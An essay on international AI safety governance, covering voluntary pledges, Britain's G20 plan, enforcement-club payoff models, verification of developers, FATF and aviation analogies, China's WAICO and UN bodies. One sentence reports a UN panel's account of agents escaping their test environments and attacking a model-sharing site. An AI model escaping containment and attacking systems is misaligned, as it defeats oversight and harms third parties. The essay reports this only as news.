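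In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping an earlier set of promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was especially low, at 17%. Some companies may have had better security than they disclosed, since they have good reasons to keep the details secret, but outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise.

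Voluntary pledges have had some effect. They have worked best when they committed signatories to one visible act by a fixed date, so that journalists and rivals could see who had failed. They have worked badly for costly precautions that nobody outside the company can observe, which are the ones developers are most tempted to cut under competition. The Paris Call is poorly designed by this measure because it sets no dates.

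Pledges can also make laws easier to pass. California's law requires safety frameworks much like those that companies first wrote voluntarily. Legislators could see that the requirement was practical, and companies that already met it had less reason to oppose it. But a government can also cite a pledge as a reason not to legislate.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants to extend this cooperation beyond its allies. In 2027 it will chair the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would seek common global principles and standards for AI, according to *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026). He repeated the plan on the day of the Paris Call, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

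The plan, now called the "Manchester Compact", has four aims. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should be confident that AI is used for good purposes and kept from people who would misuse it. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) adds that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before December's G20 summit in Miami, and will offer its expertise to other countries.

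Those details matter because almost any government could sign the four aims as they stand, but an agreed test for whether people can still shut a model down would be new. Chris Elmore, replying for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wrote that a fuller list of priorities will follow the Miami summit.

The United States is an obstacle. In September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain may be able to avoid this objection. Its first task will be to win agreement on technical standards, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, and the existing institutes could write and test those standards without a new body.

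If Washington refuses even that, Britain could go ahead with a smaller group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds growing interest in cooperation among other middle powers and recommends that Britain encourage it. However, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that guardrails against losing control of AI need both the United States and China. Middle powers can usefully share test methods and accept each other's certificates, but they cannot slow an American developer down by agreeing among themselves.

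Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain has decided to put the international agreement ahead of its own AI law. This avoids writing British rules that the G20 might soon contradict, but it also lets a government that opposes all rules delay Britain's by refusing to agree. Members of Parliament are pressing for stronger oversight at home. A British law that required testing would give the AI Security Institute the legal access to models that it now lacks.

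## Could access and penalties hold a common standard together?

Unlike the Paris Call or the Hiroshima code, a club can punish members that ignore its rules by shutting them out of something valuable. Members of an AI safety club would have to follow a common standard. In return, they might get access to frontier models, chips or the other members' markets.

### The climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) sets out how such a club might cut greenhouse gas emissions. It would need a benefit to share, dues low enough that every member still gains, a low-cost way to exclude or penalise outsiders, and members who all want to stay.

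Without a penalty, countries do too little, as allies do in Olson and Zeckhauser's theory. Ten countries of equal size would make a tenth of the effort that would be best for the world, and Nordhaus estimated about 12% for the actual world economy. Coalitions help only modestly, because each member has to do more as more countries join, while a country that leaves still enjoys most of what the others achieve. Among identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable, so ten countries would split into five pairs and make a fifth of the best effort.

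Nordhaus's remedy is a flat tariff on everything that outsiders sell to members. In a 15-region model of the world, no region joined without a tariff. When members had to price carbon dioxide at $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff was enough to secure the full gains from cooperation. A $50 price needed about 5%. But at $100, most regions preferred to stay outside and pay the tariff, which also cost them less because so few members were left to charge it. At medium tariff rates, the $100 target led to a lower global carbon price than the $50 target.

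An AI club could fail in the same way if it demanded six months of testing when most states would have accepted two. But if only the longer tests can find a dangerous ability, a two-month standard wouldn't protect anyone from it, even if every state complied.

Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and that states would honour the agreements they signed. The second assumption is harder to accept for AI than for carbon, because a government can estimate a neighbour's emissions from the fuel that country burns but has no comparable figure for how carefully a developer tested a model.

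### When cheating pays

Suppose membership is worth *v* to a state and following the standard costs it *c*. The state joins if *v* ≥ *c*. Only benefits that the club can withhold count towards *v*. Protection from an epidemic doesn't count, because outsiders get it too.

A member can also take the benefits and ignore the standard. If the club catches a cheat with probability *p*, expels it and fines it *F*, the cheat can expect *v* − *p*(*v* + *F*). An honest member gets *v* − *c*. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

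*c* ≤ *p*(*v* + *F*)

With *c* = 4, *v* = 10 and *F* = 2, the result depends on the chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Payoff from complying | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0.25 × 12 = 7 |
| **0.5** | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 |

Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught reaches one third. The state would join either way, because the 10 it gets from joining is more than the 4 it gets from staying out. A long list of members is therefore weak evidence that anyone is following the standard.

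A larger fine can make up for poor detection, but only up to a point. The fine has to be at least 6 if the chance of detection is 25%, but 70, or seven times the value of membership, if the chance is 5%. A state that the club has expelled also has little reason to pay. If the club can't collect the fine, the only penalty is the loss of membership, and the chance of detection has to be at least 40%. A tariff avoids this problem because members collect it at their own borders.

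A club can also encourage cheating by punishing members on weak evidence. Suppose it catches half of all cheats but also wrongly punishes one honest member in five. Honesty is then worth only 3.6 on average, while cheating is still worth 4.

Several weak checks can together be as effective as one strong check. If three independent checks each have a 20% chance of catching a breach, there is a 49% chance that at least one will catch it.

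### What outsiders can see

Most proposals for checking on AI developers start with computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make, and a great deal of electricity. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed ways to track both. Chip sellers and cloud companies can report who uses how much. Satellites and infrared cameras can find data centres, and customs and payment records can show where the hardware goes. They judged customs and financial records the most feasible method and devices built into the chips the least feasible, with remote sensing and inspections in between.

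These methods can reveal that a large training run took place. They reveal much less about how the developer treated the model afterwards:

| Rule | How an outsider could check | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| **Declare large training runs** | Chip sales, cloud records, electricity use, satellite images | Training split between several sites |
| **Test for dangerous abilities** | Repeat the tests with access to the model | An ability that the testers fail to bring out |
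| **Protect the model from theft** | Security audits and trial attacks | A theft that nobody has noticed |
| **Wait before using a model to build the next one** | Computer logs, interviews, evaluators inside the company | Almost anything, if the company controls the logs |

Even the first rule needs a threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. The right threshold also falls over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take only about 10²⁴ in two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ will not cover the new model.

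Test results can be hard to use against a developer. A model that fails a set of biology questions probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions is different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. An accused company could always make that argument. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

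Inspections would fill some of the gaps if governments were willing to ask for them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may be reluctant to accuse one another openly or to invite the same treatment.

A club could probably detect breaches often enough to enforce a rule that companies declare large training runs. It would need people inside the companies, or employees willing to report what they see, to enforce rules about careful testing or internal use.

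### Who decides, what violators lose and who checks

Governments, executives and researchers have proposed very different arrangements:

| Proposal | Who decides | What violators lose | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US-led standards body** | The United States, with other democracies | Perhaps access to frontier models | Not settled |
| **International testing forum** | Participating governments | Nothing | The forum's experts |
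| **Financial-stability approach** | Each government | Nothing | National regulators |
| **Enforceable standards with public seats** | Governments, companies and civil society | Whatever national law provides | Auditors |
| **Certification of countries** | An international organisation | Export markets, chip supplies | The organisation checks regulators, who check firms |
| **Conditional treaty** | AI safety institutes | Permission to continue developing a model | Institutes, private auditors, inspectors |
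| **Middle-power coalition** | Its members | Chip machines, memory chips, energy | Not settled |

The US-led body and the testing forum both came up at the working lunch in Evian on 17 June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would shape international rules. Amodei's suggestions included structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. The lunch produced no binding commitments.

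OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, came closest to describing a club. He told reporters that creating standards would be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*. Access is the *v* of the model, but nobody has explained which breaches would lead a country to lose access or who would decide whether one had occurred. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) compared the idea to a NATO for AI, but NATO's treaty contains no procedure for expelling a member.

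Altman's proposal was milder. He asked for a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and analyse risks impartially. The forum would have nothing to withhold from countries that broke the standards, but it could still help a club that penalises cheating. With better tests and impartial experts, the club would catch more cheats and wrongly punish fewer honest members.

Three days before the lunch, Carney had drawn another lesson from finance. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that Carney, who ran Canada's central bank during the 2008 crisis, saw a similar "model risk" in relying on a few AI systems. The remedy was redundancy and diversity, so that losing one supplier would not bring everything down. In August the Financial Stability Board (2026), which monitors the world financial system for the G20, published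 a letter with a similar message from its chair, Andrew Bailey. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models and banks to make sure they could recover from an attack, though the board cannot compel either to act.

Having several suppliers protects a country if one cuts it off, but it also weakens a club that relies on the threat of cutting members off. In the earlier example, suppose an expelled state could get models worth 6 elsewhere. It would then lose only 4 from expulsion instead of 10, and even with a 50% chance of detection, it could again expect to gain by cheating.

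Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the executives' proposal, but giving governments and civil society groups seats in the process and making the standards enforceable. It also calls for rules on how AI companies treat other businesses, such as giving application developers fair access to models and computing power. Including civil society groups could make breaches easier to detect, because campaigners gain from exposing ones that officials might prefer to settle quietly. But adding competition rules would make the standard more burdensome for the leading developers and give their home government another reason to stay out.

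### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the most detailed design. A new International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. To qualify, a country would need a licensing law and a regulator able to enforce it. The paper's example requires licences for models that take more than 10²⁴ operations to train, for the firms that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

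Certified countries would refuse to import goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Smaller states that couldn't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their firms. To keep the leading states interested, the board might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

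If national regulators carry out the inspections, foreign officials don't have to see a developer's secrets. But the evidence then comes from a government that may want its own developer to win. Hans Blix, who led the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared this problem to a lift that only the building's owner has inspected.

Trager and colleagues have a clever way to get members to enforce a trade ban, which each would normally rather leave to the others. Under their design, a country must write the ban into its own law before it can be certified, so the punishment happens unless somebody acts to stop it. A member that kept trading with an outsider would put its own certificate at risk. But the departure of one large member could bring the arrangement down. If the United States left, every other member would have to choose between its certificate and American AI, and each that chose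 American AI would make the certificate less valuable to the rest.

The import ban also looks harder to apply than it did in 2023. Companies now use AI to write software and design parts for many products, so almost any import could count as containing AI. Members would have to limit the ban to a list of imports, perhaps AI services and the machines that depend on them.

Trager and colleagues support their case for trade penalties with a 2022 review, which found that most international treaties had failed to achieve their aims. Treaties on trade and finance did better, as did those with enforcement. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because trade treaties mainly get countries to do something profitable, while a safety treaty has to stop them from doing something profitable.

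### A treaty that can stop a model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let AI development continue only if it passes inspection. AI safety institutes would repeatedly examine models above a threshold of computing power during their development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the developer's home state would have to make it pause development. Private auditors would check the company's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and both the United States and China would have to join.

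This proposal is the strictest of the seven towards developers but one of the vaguest about governments. A state that refused to order a pause would break the treaty, but the draft terms include no penalty. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share in AI's benefits are the most promising incentives. The institutes would also have to be independent enough to stop their own country's best model. That would be difficult for an institute whose staff report to the White House, as the American centre's staff did in November.

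### Money laundering, banks and aircraft

Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as examples of bodies whose international standards governments enforce. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has 40 recommendations, and teams of officials from other countries judge how well each country follows them. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a "black list".

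Foreign banks penalize most listed countries by treating customers from those countries as risky. The FATF itself imposes no fine on them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing.

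Countries have found it much easier to pass laws against money laundering than to make them work. The FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations in 2022, up from 36% a decade earlier. But of the 120 countries it had evaluated for results, 97% scored low or moderate on getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. An AI club that checked only whether members had passed a law could see a similar gap between laws and results.

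Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt. Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, but that crisis led to Basel III, the committee's third set of rules. The committee has no legal power, so its rules take effect only if national regulators adopt them, which they largely have. Large banks' core capital, which absorbs their losses, rose from about 7% of their risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% a decade later.

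Members still depart from the rules when it suits them. In 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and the EU faced no penalty. Members also wait for the largest of them to act. In January 2025 Britain postponed the last part of Basel III to 2027 to see what the United States would do.

Basel also has a measurement problem. Many large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. When the committee had banks assess the same loans in 2013, their estimates differed so much that a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10% could, in extreme cases, have reported 8% or 12%. AI developers that scored their own models against a shared threshold would have at least as much latitude in the results they reported.

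Civil aviation comes closest to certifying countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether each state can oversee its airlines, airports and aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and can restrict a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add US routes until September 2023. This gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government for a better regulator.

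Helping a country meet a standard can be as useful as penalizing it. After a 2016 audit found serious problems in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the main concern. As with the weakest-link goods discussed earlier, the other members also protected their own passengers by helping.

Even a respected regulator can miss a fatal flaw. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An organisation that certified countries might well have given the United States its highest rating.

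### The member that holds the models

The FATF has never had the same power over the United States, its most powerful member. In 2016 it gave the country a failing grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, a basic tool against money laundering, but American marks were good enough overall to avoid the grey list. Congress later passed a law to fix the problem, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it. Foreign banks could hardly turn away American customers in response, because so much of the world's trade uses dollars.

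This problem would be worse in an AI club based on access to American models. Suppose membership is worth 10 to each ally, and 9 of that comes from American models. Everything the allies provide is worth only 2 to the United States. If following the standard is a burden of 4, the United States won't join, because it would gain only 2. It will join if it can write a standard that is a burden of 2 or less for it. If it later breaks even that standard, the allies could take 2 away from it only if each of them gave up 9.

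The United States could also cut off access for its own purposes. In June 2026, it cut off access to Anthropic's newest models even though no ally had broken a rule. An ally has less to gain from complying if it may lose access even when it does, as does an honest member that the club sometimes punishes by mistake.

A club based on markets would be less lopsided, since every member has a market it could close to others. In Nordhaus's simulations with tariffs, the United States joined in 70% of cases and the EU in 83%. But the simulations assumed that countries that joined a treaty would carry it out. The United States helped design the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, but never ratified it.

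Other countries can discipline an American company if they control something it needs, as they did with Boeing. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day. The FAA had defended the aircraft, but grounded it on 13 March. Boeing's aircraft needed permission to fly in foreign airspace, and European regulators then insisted on reviewing the repairs themselves. Similarly, if the EU and Japan barred a frontier model from their markets until it passed a common test, the developer would have to consider the lost sales even if Washington objected.

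Washington might retaliate, as it has over Europe's digital rules, but a large enough group of allies can sometimes hold out until it backs down. In 2003 the EU and seven other governments won a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against American steel tariffs. The EU then threatened about $2.2 billion in tariffs, including some on Florida oranges, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within weeks. The United States has since blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which stopped working in 2019, so the allies could not count on the same procedure today.

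### What the other allies could withhold

Middle powers, countries with real influence but no leading AI industry, also control things that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea makes high-speed memory, Japan makes other chip equipment, and Canada and Norway have energy. guywj argues in *The Future’s Not Set* that these countries should pool such supplies and bargain for access to frontier models.

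guywj concedes that the record so far is discouraging. ASML's monopoly has given the Netherlands little influence over American export controls and has attracted more American pressure, because Washington can respond with threats over security, finance and trade. Washington could also break up a coalition by dealing with its members one at a time. If Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all threatened to withhold equipment, a private offer of model access to Japan might be enough to divide them.

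Existing export control groups have a partial remedy, a "no undercut" policy under which members do not sell what another member has refused to sell. The allies could adopt a similar policy and share whatever access they won only with governments that followed it. This would not stop a government that valued the American offer more than everything its partners could provide.

Britain has begun to look for partners on AI security. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's close relationship with the United States. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, also favours small groups of countries with complementary strengths. But allies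 have usually found it easier to join something Washington has already organised. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* notes that the EU joined Pax Silica in late June, after France had first opposed it, and that the initiative then had 24 signatories.

A more ambitious reply is to build a rival model. The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests asking some of them to return home. Money is a larger obstacle than talent. The policy analyst Anton Leicht estimates that a competitive laboratory outside the United States would cost $500 billion. In response, guywj argues that a bargaining coalition would cost far less to try. If the coalition held together, its members could use the same organisation to build the laboratory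 later.

Chatham House recommends a cheaper course for individual countries, which is to find one or two specialities that AI companies need and trade them for guaranteed long-term access. That could protect a country from a price rise or a change of company policy, but it would not have helped in June, because a developer cannot promise to disobey its government. The guarantee would have to come from Washington, preferably in a treaty or a law that officials could not quickly set aside.

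*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that allies threaten to turn to China if the United States refuses them adequate access. The threat might work if Washington believed it, but a country that relies on American soldiers would struggle to make it convincing. It would also be a poor way to protect a safety standard, since competing for allies gives both powers a reason to offer looser terms.

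### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) describes coordination as close to impossible under present conditions, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use its aftermath. The precedents partly support this advice. The Basel Committee and its toughest rules both followed bank failures, and the FAA began assessing foreign regulators after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990.

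A crisis makes voters more willing to make sacrifices for safety but leaves little time to design a club. Allies that wanted one would need to settle much of it beforehand, including what evidence would prove a breach, who would inspect, and which supplies or markets each member would cut off. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harmful incidents now, partly because the public may not accept strict rules until it has seen concrete harm. Those reports could also give a future club a record of whether each developer had disclosed its accidents or waited for others to find them.

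## Should a common standard include China and the rest of the world?

A club of allies would leave out China, which makes the strongest models outside the United States. It would also leave out well over a hundred countries that have no frontier developers but could still suffer if a model helped someone start an epidemic or shut down a payment network. Some governments and researchers want all of them involved from the start. Others would let allies write the standard first and invite everyone else later.

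### Why start with allies?

Small groups can agree faster. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a draft. Ten governments would all accept it 60% of the time, but the 193 members of the UN would all accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. Large bodies avoid this problem by voting, but a state that loses the vote on a costly safety rule may ignore it.

Allies can also share material that they would not show to a rival. A good test of cyber safeguards contains working attacks, and a good test for biological risk indicates what a novice would need to know. Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946, so they already have procedures for handling such secrets. A committee with Chinese and Russian members would have to leave out the most sensitive tests.

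Allies that agree on a standard first can also use their markets as leverage. A Chinese developer would then have to meet the standard to sell in Europe or Japan, whereas if China helped write it, China could demand changes before promising anything. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report, says that Macron wanted to make agreement with the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access, and that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by 23 November.

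### What an allied standard would miss

How much protection an allied standard gives depends on whether the danger comes from accidents or misuse. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, six of them in allied countries, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.6%. A standard that halves the risk at the six allied developers lowers it to 6.8%, and extending the standard to all ten lowers it to 4.9%. The allied standard would therefore achieve about 60% of the reduction that a global one would.

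Misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because an attacker can use a model from any of the four developers outside the standard. The allies' safeguards achieve almost nothing if those models are as capable as the ones the standard covers, but they allow about six months for repairs if those models are six months behind.

Excluded states also have a reason to write rival standards. Once two groups of companies have built products around different standards, someone must pay to switch if the standards are merged. An allied standard meant to become global could therefore make a split permanent. This risk matters most for protocols and test methods. Rival safety limits can coexist more easily, since a model that meets the stricter limit usually meets the looser one too.

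### Chinese models in American products

Companies in allied markets already use Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. They gave Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, covered their findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

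An American company can download such a model and run it on its own computers. The model's Chinese developer chose the training data and safeguards, and would not be subject to an allied standard for developers. The standard might even increase total risk by raising the price of allied models. Suppose 100 companies use allied models that create one unit of risk each, and the standard reduces this to 0.7. If ten of the companies switch to cheaper outside models that create two units each, the total falls from 100 to 83. If 25 switch, the total is 102.5, which is higher than it was without the standard.

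Allied governments can close part of this gap without China. Their testing institutes can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. The governments can also apply the standard to the company that uses a model instead of its developer. A travel website would then have to show that its booking agent was safe whether the model came from California or Hangzhou.

Neither measure would stop a criminal who downloads the weights and removes the safeguards. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can prevent that, and only before release. The House chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. Those steps would reduce American dependence on China, but an American open-weight model with the same abilities would be just as easy to misuse.

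The spread of Chinese models weakens the argument for a standard on releasing dangerous models that covers only allied countries. It matters much less for an allied standard on using AI in hospitals, banks or government offices, because those organisations are subject to allied countries' laws.

### China's offer

China set out its position in a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in developing countries in 2024, and a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. The 2023 initiative supports human control of AI and risk-based testing, and opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. The 2025 plan describes AI as a potential international public good and favours setting technical standards through existing bodies, including ISO, IEC and the ITU.

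On 17 June 2026, as the G7 leaders in Evian finished discussing access for "trusted partners", the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new AI organisation. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) contrasted the invitation and China's cheap or free models with the American approach.

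WAICO's founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that WAICO answered the call of the "Global South", or developing countries. The agreement commits the organisation to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but these aims are too general for a developer to use in deciding when to hold back a model.

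China has also argued that digital sovereignty means countries should be free to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, said this at a UN meeting in July, according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He also called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Founding a separate organisation, WAICO, in Shanghai ten days later is in tension with that position, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

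China calls AI itself an "international public good", while the scientists in Venice meant AI safety. The phrase fits China's open-weight models better than the closed American ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any number of people can copy them, and excluding anyone is impractical. But users still need computers to run the model, and the developer can keep its next model closed. People who want to do harm can also get the weights.

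### An American reading

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China presents itself as a provider of public goods to win support in developing countries. They also argue that the spread of Chinese standards would make Chinese models easier to export and American ones more expensive to sell. Low-cost open-weight models could help entrench those standards.

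They also object to the content of Chinese standards. A Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark has a category for "sensitive politics", which includes territorial sovereignty and major national policies. A model could therefore score lower on safety for answering a question about Taiwan in a way Beijing dislikes, and few democracies would want their regulators to adopt such a test.

There is good evidence that China wants influence, but the United States and the EU also promote rules that suit their own companies. An African country can gain from Chinese training or a free model whatever China's motive for providing it. It can also use a Chinese method for testing medical software and leave out the political questions. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but they still want the United States to take part in international negotiations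 because staying away leaves the drafting to China.

American officials have preferred to organise an alternative. In June they launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, said more than 20 countries supported the initiative, and dismissed "the myth of AI global governance" in the UN and the "so-called" WAICO, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). By the end of July, the United States and China each had between 20 and 30 governments behind a general statement about AI.

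### What the UN offers

The UN has two new bodies for AI, neither of which can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and will publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly two-day meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) notes that the UN designed the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum and gave it no new money from the UN's regular budget.

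The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. American allies in Europe and Asia broke with the United States and voted in favour, as did China and Russia, the Inquirer reported.

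The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July, when the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping up with AI's abilities. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. In September the panel described how OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A published explanation of an accident is a public good in the strict sense, so this work could be valuable even to a government that rejects every UN rule.

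At the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not otherwise implement them.

The deadline is very ambitious. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel in September 2024. The General Assembly took 11 months to create it and almost six more to appoint its members. The panel's preliminary report came out 22 months after the recommendation. The next Dialogue, in May 2027, will have no power to negotiate a framework, so governments would need to set up another process. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not chosen a successor when he spoke, according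 to Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already warned on 23 September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was speaking for the United States at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

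The United States sometimes signs broad statements. In February, it and China were among the 86 countries that endorsed the New Delhi summit's call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the statement contained no concrete commitments to regulate. The United States seems to object more as an international body gets closer to overseeing American companies.

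### Who writes the rule, and who pays?

The General Assembly vote was popular among developing countries partly because they have had little say elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries outside the existing international initiatives on AI governance. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while more than 150 countries have no such centres.

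Calling AI safety a global public good can make this imbalance worse. A few countries chose to build the technology, and the same few would probably write the safety rules. Yet if safety benefits everyone, every country seems obliged to help provide it, and any country that refuses seems to be free-riding. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the Bridgetown summit that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them.

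The philosopher Robert Nozick made a similar objection to such duties in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting music and stories, for one day a year each. Your turn comes after you have enjoyed listening for months. Nozick thought you had no duty to give up your day, because you never agreed to the scheme. Barbados could likewise benefit from safer models without having a duty to contribute to an inspection system that others designed.

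Nozick's argument about consent is much stronger against making a country share the cost of safety than against requiring a dangerous developer to use safeguards. A neighbour who refuses to broadcast harms nobody, but a country that let a company train a dangerous model without safeguards could harm people everywhere.

The same duty can cost some countries far more than others relative to the size of their economies. Suppose a standard requires each country to run a testing institute for $20 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Barbados's economy but less than 0.001% of Britain's, so the burden on Barbados is roughly 500 times as heavy. If a country loses access to chips because it can't afford the institute, the standard penalizes it for having a small economy.

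A rule can also harm countries that do not have to carry it out. If each country demands its own certificate and each certificate costs $1 million, a developer will not sell in a market that brings in $300,000. A clinic there might lose a tool that reads X-rays well. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements should not perpetuate existing inequalities between countries or unduly restrict the use of AI to reduce poverty.

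### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators faced the same complaint. The UN climate convention of 1992 makes all countries responsible for protecting the climate, but their duties depend on how much they contributed to the problem and what they can afford. Rich countries had produced most of the greenhouse gases and had more money, so under the convention they should take the lead.

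The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding limits only for industrialised countries. That summer the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries. China, which had no binding limit, overtook the United States as the largest emitter about nine years later. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the fixed division between industrialised and developing countries. Every country now submits its own plan, but rich countries still have to provide finance.

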